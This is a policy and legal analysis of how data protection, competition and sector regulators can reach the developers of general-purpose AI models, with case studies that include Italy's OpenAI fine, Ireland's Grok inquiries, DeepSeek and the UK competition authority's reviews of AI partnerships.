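# Can sector regulators reach the developers of general-purpose AI models under existing law?

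## How a regulator's remit meets the AI supply chain

A general-purpose AI model has many possible uses that its maker did not specify. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and far more businesses build those models into their own products. Few countries have a regulator for the models themselves, but almost all have regulators for the fields in which people use them, such as competition, personal data, medical devices, finance and communications. Legislatures gave these regulators their powers before general-purpose models existed, with other companies in mind. Whether the powers extend to the companies that train the models, or only to the businesses that sell products made with them, depends on the wording of each statute and on how the model reached the person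 who used it.

### From developer to user

The AI supply chain has four links. An upstream developer trains a general-purpose model and releases it or sells access to it. An integrator builds someone else's model into its own product, with or without further training. A deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses the product in its work. The last link is the person affected, who may have typed the question or, like a patient whose doctor consulted the product, may never have seen it. One company can hold several of these positions. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, start further back, with chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers, and count seven stages, the last being the end user.

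Official definitions divide the supply chain differently. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to a public consultation, defines an "AI developer" in its glossary as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines models and applications. The term therefore covers both the company that trained a model and a start-up that pays to use that model and adds a new interface. The glossary has a separate entry for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, but readers cannot assume that "developer" on its own in British guidance means a company such as OpenAI or Google.

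The distinction between an AI system's developer and the firm using it mattered less for older, single-task systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the maker of a credit-scoring tool, for example, usually works with its customer, and both know what the tool is for. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. Another firm can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) without knowing how it was built, and nobody can then cleanly separate the original model's contribution from the second firm's.

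Suppose a patient with weak kidneys asks an AI model how much of a prescribed painkiller she can take in a day, and a saver asks the same model whether to move his pension out of his employer's scheme. The model recommends too high a dose to the patient and wrongly advises the saver to transfer, which would cost him a guaranteed income. These answers can reach the patient and the saver by three routes.

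A patient or saver who uses a model developer's own chatbot app deals directly with the company that trained the model. That company runs the chatbot under its own name, writes its standing instructions, stores the conversations and decides what it will refuse to discuss.

When an integrator builds a product on paid access to a model, the model stays on the developer's servers. The integrator's software sends it questions through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that programs use to exchange requests. A health-software firm sells a dosing assistant to the patient's hospital, and a financial-software firm sells a retirement planner to the saver's pension provider. These integrators write the instructions and the marketing, but the developer processes every question and can change the model or cut a customer off.

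With downloaded weights, the hospital's engineers run a copy of the model on their own machines, using trained parameters the developer has published. The developer sees neither the question nor the answer and cannot recall the copy. The mistake about the painkiller is the same on every route, but which company could notice it varies.

Britain's regulators already divide responsibility for AI supply chains among themselves. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and includes a voice-recognition model, bought from another company, to transcribe doctors' comments. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency assesses the tool's safety, the Care Quality Commission looks at the hospital's care, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can request documents describing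 the models inside the tool. The safety assessment covers the finished tool, so regulators learn about the voice model mostly from its documentation.

### What a remit contains

A regulator's remit is the set of companies, activities and harms over which a statute gives it power. The remit has four parts, and a regulator that lacks any of them will struggle to do anything about the patient's dose.

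The trigger is the fact that brings a company within a regulator's remit, such as processing personal data or selling a medical device. Territory is the connection to the country that the statute requires. Most countries host none of the leading developers, and models cross borders easily. Wang and colleagues ask what a European regulator should do about a local firm that fine-tunes a model for its own purpose, if the developer trained that model unlawfully on Europeans' personal data. Such cases are harder when anyone anywhere can download the model's weights.

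A regulator's reach also depends on its powers to demand information. Brown observes that many deployers cannot meet their own legal duties until companies further up the chain tell them how a system was built. A regulator that can question only the hospital will learn what the supplier chose to tell the hospital, and the supplier may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

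Once a regulator has found a breach, it can order remedies such as a fine, a change to a product or a halt to sales. The effect of an order depends on who in the supply chain receives it. An order against the hospital protects that hospital's patients, while one against the integrator protects all its customers. Only an order against the developer can change the model itself, but it doesn't change copies that other people have already downloaded.

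### Four kinds of trigger

Of the four parts, the trigger does most to settle whether a regulator can reach an upstream developer. Triggers fall into four kinds.

Competition authorities and consumer protection agencies mainly enforce statutes that apply to a company's conduct in a market, so they do not need to establish what a model is for. A developer that sells access to its model, advertises its chatbot or signs a partnership with a cloud company is doing the sort of thing these bodies examine.

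Others apply to the handling of data. Data protection law puts its main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that trains a model on web pages that contain names and life histories makes those decisions itself, before any product exists. The patient's question about her kidneys is also personal data, but whether the developer is the controller for it depends on the route.

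A third group depends on a product's purpose or activity. Medical device law looks to the intended purpose, meaning the use that a manufacturer claims for its product. Financial law applies to activities that need a regulator's permission, which may include advising someone on a pension. Online safety law applies to particular types of service. Developers of general-purpose models tend not to claim a particular purpose, so when an integrator advertises a dosing assistant built on such a model, the integrator triggers medical device law rather than the developer.

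Finally, a statute can let an authority designate a company by name, which makes the company subject to certain duties. UK financial authorities can designate a supplier on which financial firms depend as a "critical third party". Designation can reach an upstream developer regardless of what it says about its products, but only if the company meets the statutory conditions and the authority decides to use the power.

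The table shows whether the triggering fact is true of the upstream developer for each combination of the four kinds and three routes. It considers only the logic of each trigger, and regulators and courts have complicated several of the answers.

| Kind of trigger | Developer's own app | Integrator's product, paid access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct in a market | Yes | Yes, in selling access | Probably, though a free release is a harder case |
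| Handling of data | Yes, for training and for conversations | Yes for training; conversations depend on who decides how to use them | For training only |
| Purpose or activity | Depends on what the developer claims and what the app does | Usually true of the integrator instead | Usually true of the integrator or deployer instead |
| Designation | If an authority names the developer | If an authority names the developer | Unlikely, as there is no continuing service to oversee |

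So the row for purpose and activity is the weakest, and the patient and the saver would most naturally rely on it, since it contains the medicines and financial regulators.

Wang and colleagues make a respectable case for regulators concentrating on how general-purpose models are used, and with what consequences, rather than on the models themselves. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and these uses share no purpose and few risks. A rule for the model itself would have to rest on technical measurements such as training computation, which they consider bad guides to harm. But they do not exempt upstream developers, who are few, keep control over the systems they release and have customers who depend on them. Curl and Rozenshtein add that applications can inherit a base model's weaknesses, which is a reason to look for those weaknesses before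 the model spreads.

The disagreement is about who can fix the fault. The firm that sells the dosing assistant can restrict it to approved dosing tables and test it on kidney patients, which no developer could do for every product made with its model. But the firm cannot retrain the model. Brown warns that small companies that serve customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk that comes from further up the supply chain. A rule triggered by a product's purpose puts the duty on the firm that knows how the product is used, but often misses the developer that can fix the model. That is tolerable only as long as the firm has some leverage over the developer.

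### The UK's choice since 2023

The UK relies mainly on existing regulators to govern AI. In its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023), the government declined to create an AI regulator and said it would regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. The foreword gives the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, even though the technology is the same. Regulators were to apply five principles within their existing remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

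The principles had no statutory force at first, though ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have due regard to them. The principles could guide regulators in using existing powers but could not give them new ones. The law firm Walker Morris (2023) noted that some regulators feared they lacked the statutory basis even to consider the principles. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) records the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones's warning of "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

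Within a year the government had conceded part of this. Its 2024 response acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose systems pose particular challenges to a context-based framework, and made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop them. It put off legislating until it understood the risks better. In the meantime it gave regulators £10 million to build AI expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans by the end of April 2024. According to the UK government, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the sector-based approach, which is unsurprising because it placed little regulatory burden on them.

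Labour won the July 2024 election on a promise of binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that month repeated the aim. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues found that the government had not yet delivered it. Little had changed by 30 July 2026, the cut-off date for the survey by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists twelve binding British provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The country's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it has no statutory mandate and sees only those that companies choose to submit.

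### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues studied what economically or diplomatically important jurisdictions without a leading developer of their own have done about general-purpose AI. They covered the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the UK, France, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read statutes, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models; prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found no provision, they recorded its absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan.

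The researchers found 101 relevant instruments containing 382 provisions. Twenty-five of the instruments, with 97 of the provisions, govern a single sector, and all 25 come from ten jurisdictions. Of those 97 provisions, 21 concern financial services, 17 digital services, 12 criminal law, 11 elections, 10 the courts, 9 children's safety, 8 health, 5 cybersecurity and 4 competition. The other ten jurisdictions had only instruments about AI in general. Of the 144 public bodies that the researchers identified, 113 existed before being asked to deal with AI.

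Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the whole collection are in binding law. All five financial instruments are guidance or similar soft law, but the researchers class 15 of the instruments' 21 provisions as enforceable in practice, because the bodies that issued them already have powers over the firms they address. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI puts its licence at risk.

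That kind of force depends on a prior relationship, and upstream developers seldom have one with a sector regulator. Only 25 of the 97 sector provisions apply to AI providers. Four treat the general-purpose model itself as the thing to evaluate. Three of these come from Singapore and one from Britain's competition authority, and Schwab and colleagues class all four as unenforceable. The enforceable sector provisions all apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation, which in the running example means the hospital and the pension provider.

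The researchers chose the sample for its range, so the figures do not represent the world. The survey also leaves out court rulings and laws that do not specifically address general-purpose AI. An ordinary data protection or competition statute that never mentions AI may therefore be missing from the survey and still give a regulator its strongest power over a developer. The survey is good evidence of what authorities have written about these models, but much weaker evidence of what they could do under existing law.

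An existing duty to report data breaches, service outages or suspicious transactions may never apply to a model failure that involves none of them, however serious the result. South Korea's general AI statute imposes duties on model developers but created no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's voluntary financial-sector guidelines ask financial companies to tell the supervisor immediately when an AI incident risks becoming systemic. That request does not extend to the company that trained the model, which is not a financial company, although a draft rule for operators of the most powerful systems was out for consultation in mid-2026.

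## Data protection: training on personal data

Data protection authorities can act much earlier than a medicines regulator, which has to wait until somebody sells a medical product. Data protection law applies as soon as a company copies a web page with a person's name on it. In the European Union that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both cover the "processing" of personal data, which includes almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to computing with it. A developer that gathers a large part of the public web to train a model processes data about millions of people. It is legally responsible for that processing even if it never launches a chatbot and people use the model only through other companies' products.

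If a developer trained a model on a patients' forum post in which the patient with weak kidneys described her illness under her own name, she has rights against the developer, even if her hospital never bought a dosing assistant.

### Controllers at training, fine-tuning and use

The GDPR distinguishes controllers from processors, which handle data only on a controller's instructions and have lighter duties. Companies that jointly decide the purpose and means of processing are joint controllers. A company's role depends on the activity, so one developer can be a controller when it trains a model, a processor when it answers a hospital's questions, and a controller again when it keeps those questions to improve its next model.

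The national authorities that enforce the GDPR meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the board for a common position on AI models because the national authorities did not have one. The EDPB replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that developing and deploying a model may be one processing activity or several, with successive or joint controllers. It set no fixed rule for the AI supply chain, but it wants the companies to settle their roles before the processing starts.

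Data protection regulators can reach developers most easily at the training stage, because the developer is plainly the controller. The developer cannot list every future use of a general-purpose model, but the EDPB still expects it to describe the type of model, the functions it expects and whether it plans to sell the model.

A health-software firm that fine-tunes a copy of the model on hospital letters has chosen both the data and the purpose, so the firm or the hospital is the controller for the letters. If the developer runs the fine-tuning on its own servers, it usually does so as a processor. As Wang and colleagues noted, the developer of a base model need not know that anyone is fine-tuning it, or for what purpose. A developer that does not know is not responsible for the letters, but it remains responsible for the original training.

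Responsibility for the patient's question depends on how it reaches the model. In the developer's own app, the developer decides what happens to the conversation and is the controller for it. With paid access, the hospital normally decides why her details go to the model, and the integrator and the developer handle them on its behalf. They act on its behalf only while they follow its instructions, and a developer that saves her question to train a later model is using it for its own purpose. With downloaded weights, only the hospital's engineers process the question.

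### Which legal basis a developer can claim

A controller needs a legal basis for every processing activity, and the GDPR offers six, including consent and the performance of a contract. A developer that copies public web pages has no contact with the people named on them, so it cannot realistically ask for consent and has no contract to rely on. That leaves "legitimate interests", which permits processing that serves a lawful interest unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it.

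The EDPB accepts that a developer may be able to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, and it sets out three steps. The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time. Building a conversational assistant can qualify. It must then show that it needs the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work and that the amount of data is proportionate. Finally, it must weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses.

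Most of the argument is about how to weigh the developer's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. A saver who complained about his pension on a public forum ten years ago knew that strangers might read the complaint, but he would hardly have expected a company to train a commercial model on it. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether the information was public, what sort of site it came from, what privacy settings the site offered and whether people know that their data are online. Protective measures can count in the developer's favour only if the GDPR does not already require them. Examples include skipping sites that object to automated copying, keeping a list of people who want to be left out before collection starts, and erasing data on request when the law does not require it.

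Courts have accepted some of developers' arguments. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training models on its adult users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. Meta could notify its users and offer them a way to object, which a developer that scrapes other companies' sites cannot easily do.

The EDPB's analysis left out a serious difficulty with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An exception exists for information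 that people have plainly made public themselves, but it would not cover a forum post someone wrote about a cousin's kidneys. Applied literally to a crawl of the web, the ruling would make almost all training on scraped text unlawful, but no authority is known to have pressed the point that far against a developer. The European Commission has meanwhile proposed amending the GDPR through its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the package would add new grounds of legitimate interest for AI training and redefine personal data.

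### When a model still contains personal data

Whether the GDPR still applies to a model after training depends on whether the model still holds personal data. The model stores parameters, not a list of people. Parameters are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. But researchers have made models repeat passages of that text, including names, and have inferred from a model's behaviour whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

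The Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB said that it does not, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, the probability of extracting that data from the model itself and the probability of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

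This test is hard to pass for a model trained on much of the web, because the model fails if it reliably outputs even one person's address. The developer has to supply the evidence, which can include how it filtered the data, whether it used differential privacy (a training method that limits how much any one record can influence the parameters) and how well the model withstood known attacks. Withstanding those attacks doesn't show that the model would withstand others. A developer that cannot document its claim may breach the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone. Some models can never pass, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

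How a developer releases a model affects whether the model counts as anonymous. A filter that blocks answers containing home addresses lowers the risk from questions, but it does not stop someone with a copy of the model from examining the weights directly. The EDPB accepts that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one that is open to the public. A developer that publishes weights will therefore find it harder to show that its model is anonymous. If it cannot show this, a hospital running a downloaded copy is processing the personal data inside the model as well as its patients' questions.

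### What unlawful training means for later users

The EDPB considers three scenarios in which an authority finds that a developer had no legal basis for training. They differ in whether the model still holds personal data and in who runs it.

In the simplest scenario, a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data, the model retains the data, and the developer uses the model in its own chatbot. An order to delete the data would also prevent the chatbot from drawing on them. Without such an order, the chatbot's use of the data is not automatically unlawful. The authority has to ask whether training and running the model serve separate purposes. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against the developer.

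When another company takes over a model that still holds personal data, that company, perhaps the firm selling the dosing assistant, must show that it appropriately checked whether the developer had trained the model lawfully. The EDPB expects it to consider where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has already found a breach. Higher risks call for a closer check. Some suppliers will be able to produce a declaration under the EU's AI Act that their system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account but need not accept it.

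The duty to check gives integrators a reason to question developers, and a published finding against a developer would cause problems for all its customers. It is less clear how far the duty extends. The EDPB describes a company that "acquired" the model and processes the data itself. That description fits a company that downloads the weights, but it fits poorly when a company pays for access, because the model never leaves the developer's servers.

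In the remaining scenario, the developer trains unlawfully but makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later users, though they must still handle new data, such as the patient's question, lawfully. The authority can punish the developer for the training, but the developer could pay a fine and keep the unlawfully trained model. For a developer that has already scraped the web, proving anonymity may be worth more than finding a good legal basis.

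### Reaching a developer abroad

The GDPR applies to companies with an establishment in the EU, and to companies without one that offer goods or services to people there, free or paid, or monitor their behaviour. The UK GDPR has the same structure. Offering a chatbot to people in Italy counts as offering a service, so the GDPR covers the developer's processing of their conversations. It is less clear whether it covers training, since a developer may finish training a model in California before anybody in Europe can use it. The GDPR covers processing "related to" the offer. OpenAI disputed that training was related in this way when it challenged a fine in a Rome court, but the court decided the case on another ground.

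Data protection law can also reach foreign companies whose processing relates to monitoring people in its territory. The leading British case involves Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a search engine for faces. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined it just over £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. A tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023, reasoning that Clearview then served only foreign law enforcement and security bodies, whose activities fell outside the statute. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled for the regulator. It held that having foreign states as customers does not exempt a private company from the UK GDPR, and that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in the UK. It sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal.

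The ruling establishes that scraping from abroad can bring a company within UK law even if it has no UK office or customers. It is less useful against developers of general-purpose models, because Clearview organised its collection around individuals so that others could find them, whereas a model developer wants the text and usually has no interest in who wrote it. For most developers, the safer argument is still that they offer a service to people in the UK.

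### Italy's fine on OpenAI and the one-stop-shop

Under the GDPR, if a company has its main or only EU establishment in one member state, that state's authority leads on any processing that affects people across borders. The other national authorities can take part and object, but they cannot normally issue their own decisions. This system is known as the one-stop-shop. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority may pursue it separately.

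OpenAI moved from the second position to the first while Italy was investigating it. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports, as it records in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban twelve days later, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered changes, including an information campaign.

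The authority brought formal charges in January 2024, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media. One charge concerned the making of the model itself, that OpenAI had failed to show it had identified a legal basis for training before it began. The others were failing to report the breach, giving people inadequate privacy information, having no system to check users' ages, and not running the campaign the authority had ordered in 2023.

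On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled Garante Privacy's whole decision against OpenAI without considering whether the charges were true. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian charges. The judge held that Garante Privacy should have sent the case to the DPC at that point.

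Garante Privacy had argued that it remained competent for breaches that ended before that date, and it had already sent Ireland the files on the continuing ones. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that a pending case moves to a new lead authority at any time before a final decision. The EDPB wrote that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which the judge took to mean that it can also arise with finished ones. She added that if competence depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which authority could bring the case. Other national authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

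The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take up the charges. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (June 2026), doubt that it can. They argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI's conduct at launch predates its Irish establishment. OpenAI had 72 hours to report the March 2023 breach, and that deadline passed before OpenAI Ireland existed as a company. If Christakis and Monga are right, Italy has lost the power to punish that conduct and no other authority has gained it. They suggest that the Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

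The objection is strong for the missed breach report and weaker for training. Under any reading of the rule, Ireland can examine the models OpenAI has trained since February 2024. The training behind the ChatGPT that launched in 2022 may have escaped review. The judgment is also a first-instance ruling by a single judge, who split the costs because the questions were new. PPC Land noted in June 2026 that Garante Privacy could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

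The 2023 ban accomplished more than the fine, producing changes within weeks. The Rome judge confirmed that national authorities can still order provisional measures in an emergency, even when another country's authority leads the case. They can use this power to suspend a service temporarily, but not to establish whether the developer trained its model lawfully.

### Ireland and Grok

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so much of what happens to upstream developers will depend on the DPC's willingness to act. The DPC can impose large fines, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists one of €530 million on TikTok for sending European users' data to China. But the campaign group noyb, a critic of the regulator, says the DPC has collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines on major companies, PPC Land reports.

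The DPC's first test case on training is Grok, xAI's family of models, offered on the social network X. An earlier investigation ended after court proceedings, when X promised to permanently stop training on Europeans' posts, according to The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again*. On 11 April 2025 the DPC opened a new inquiry into whether the use of public posts to train Grok was lawful and transparent.

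The Data Protection Commission's inquiry is into X's Irish company, although xAI developed the models. *Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2025) explains that the inquiry covers the part of the training data that X controlled. A company that hands over its users' posts for training is responsible for them as their controller, so an authority can sometimes reach training through the supplier of the data. This approach works best when the supplier and the developer have the same owner, as X and xAI did by then. It would do little about text that a developer scraped itself.

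In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry into the same Irish company, over the use of Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. It will consider whether X had a legal basis, built data protection into the feature and assessed the risks beforehand (*Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X (XIUC)*, 2026). European Business Magazine (2026) reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office was also investigating, as was the EU under online safety law. Neither Irish inquiry has led to a publicly known decision. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of global turnover.

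### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU establishment when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so Italy could act alone. According to Garante Privacy (2026), the app drew millions of downloads within days. The authority sent questions on 28 January. The two companies behind the service replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

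Garante Privacy found that the website still worked for people who had already registered, and concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service in Italy. In *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) it ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that they had failed to cooperate, had published an incomplete privacy policy in English only, had not given a legal basis for each use of data, had stored data in China without the required safeguards and had not appointed an EU representative. It imposed no fine at that stage and reserved further measures until the end of its investigation.

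None of these findings concerns the training of DeepSeek's models. The order does not affect Italian firms that run a copy of a DeepSeek model on their own servers, because DeepSeek had published model weights before the order and these firms send nothing to China. Christakis and Monga count a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel. They warn that, on the Rome judge's reasoning, every pending case would fall if the company opened an office in one member state and gained recognition there before the authorities reached their decisions.

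DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. It suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, after the commission raised concerns. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they had typed, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The commission recommended corrections, and the app returned to Korean stores later that month. Here too, the regulator dealt with the developer as the operator of an app.

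Most enforcement against chatbot companies is similar. Multiplayer.it reports that Garante Privacy also fined Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion chatbots, €158,000 over its handling of data. Authorities outside the company can see a privacy policy, a missing age check or a leak. To prove that a developer trained a model unlawfully, they need to know what was in the training set, which developers rarely publish.

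### Deleting data from a trained model

The EDPB confirms that an authority can order a developer to delete a model, which is the most powerful order available. It lists the options in rising order of severity: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, erasing the unlawfully processed part of the training data and, where that cannot be done, erasing the whole dataset or the model. The authority must choose a proportionate measure, and may consider how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, what compliance would cost and whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

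Erasing one person's data from a model is technically difficult because each training example slightly changes a vast number of parameters, so the patient's forum post is not stored in any one place. Removing it with certainty means deleting it from the dataset and training again, which for a leading model costs many millions of dollars. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model so that it no longer produces certain information, or filter its answers. The EDPB writes of techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data, and they are not fully reliable. Under a proportionality test, scrapping an entire general-purpose model over one person's post will rarely be justified, but it might be where a developer had ignored the law for a whole category of data.

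In January 2025 South Korea's data protection commission ordered Alipay, the Chinese payments company, to destroy a model it had built with data from customers of Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, to score those customers' ability to pay. This remedy was practicable because the model had one purpose and one owner, and the commission knew whose data had gone into it. No authority is known to have ordered the deletion of a general-purpose model.

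Delay weakens the remedy further. The Italian fine on OpenAI was annulled sixteen months after it was imposed and more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. By then, OpenAI had long since replaced the model that prompted the case.

An order may come too late if the developer has released the model's weights openly. The GDPR requires a controller that erases data to tell everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If thousands of strangers have downloaded the model, the developer does not know whom to tell. An authority could in principle pursue each European organisation running a copy that still holds personal data, since each is a controller in its own right. Italian law goes further than the GDPR and forbids any use of data processed in breach of the rules. But a company that serves no one in Europe and is based in a country without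 such laws can keep its copy, and anyone can download the weights again from there.

### Harms that involve no personal data

The patient's question about her painkiller is health data, so the hospital must have a legal basis for using it and must keep it secure. Even if the hospital and the developer meet these duties, she can still receive too high a dose, because the error lies in how the model handles medicine. Her lawyer might argue that a wrong dose in her record is inaccurate personal data, which she can require the controller to correct. But on most routes the controller is the hospital, and the correction would change her record, not the model.

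The GDPR's limits on automated decisions do not protect the saver either. They cover decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Bad advice to leave a pension scheme is not such a decision, because the saver can ignore it.

Some of the gravest dangers do not involve personal data. A model may explain how to make a poison, or help an attacker break into a power company's network. If a developer's own agents break into other people's systems and expose private records, its data protection duties apply, but the wider danger does not depend on whose records they find. An authority could still examine the training set, which is sure to contain names, and order the developer to remove them, but this would not make the model any less able to explain how to make a poison.

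## Competition law: market power and partnerships

Competition law applies to any company that does business in a market, whether or not it handles personal data and even if it gives its product away. A developer does not need an office in the country, because the usual test is whether its conduct affects competition there. The British authority has examined several deals in which both companies were American.

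Competition law protects rivalry between firms, so an authority can act only if it shows that a merger or practice weakens that rivalry or probably will. Suppose the firm that sells the saver's retirement planner pays for access to a developer's model, and the developer launches its own planner and cuts the firm off. If the developer has enough market power, a competition authority may be able to restore the firm's access. It can do nothing about the planner's bad advice, which a saver could just as easily receive in a competitive market.

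### When a partnership counts as a merger

Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and several developers have obtained it through deals with cloud companies that stop short of a sale. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments among the biggest technology and AI companies, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. The CMA reviewed five of them, according to the law firm Weil. One was Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral, which fell outside the CMA's powers. Of the other four, two involved Anthropic, one OpenAI and one Inflection.

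The CMA can review a deal only if it meets three conditions. First, two businesses must have ceased to be distinct, which happens when one gains control of the other. Second, the deal must be large enough. In 2024, this meant that the target had a UK turnover above £70 million or that the two businesses together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. Third, the CMA must act within four months of the deal's completion or, if later, of when the material facts become known.

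Control has three levels. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control is the ability to decide that policy without a controlling interest, and a controlling interest is outright legal control. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI met all three conditions. Inflection trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two of the founders, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, but did not buy the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) still treats the deal as a merger, because an "enterprise" is a set of business activities and need not be a legal entity. The engineers had taken their know-how to Microsoft and continued to work there on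 the products they had planned at Inflection. The CMA added that acquiring such a team might be enough even without other assets.

The CMA measured the deal's size by counting UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of visits, and the deal added at most five percentage points. Microsoft's share included ChatGPT because the CMA considered that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since investing in it in 2019. Counting visits includes free chatbots that earn nothing, but it would miss models that people download and run themselves.

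On 4 September 2024, the CMA decided that it had the power to review the deal but that the deal would not substantially lessen competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and struggled to keep them. Competitors could copy its main attraction, an emotionally sensitive manner. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's models named a feature that made the models more attractive than those of established rivals.

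Other authorities got less far with the same deal. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also regarded the hiring as a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped the matter in September 2024, after the member states that had referred it withdrew their requests.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did not meet the thresholds for merger review because Anthropic was too small in Britain. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, become its main cloud provider and obtained a right to advise its managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that such arrangements can in principle add up to material influence, but does not decide whether these did. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies' combined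 share of supply was below 25 per cent under every description the CMA tried of what they supplied.

Google also held a stake in Anthropic, and in this case the CMA did decide whether the investor had material influence. It found that Google did not. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google's shares carried no votes and it had no seat on the board. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and some had comparable expertise, including Amazon, whose presence supported the finding. Anthropic also bought computing power from more than one supplier, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from others.

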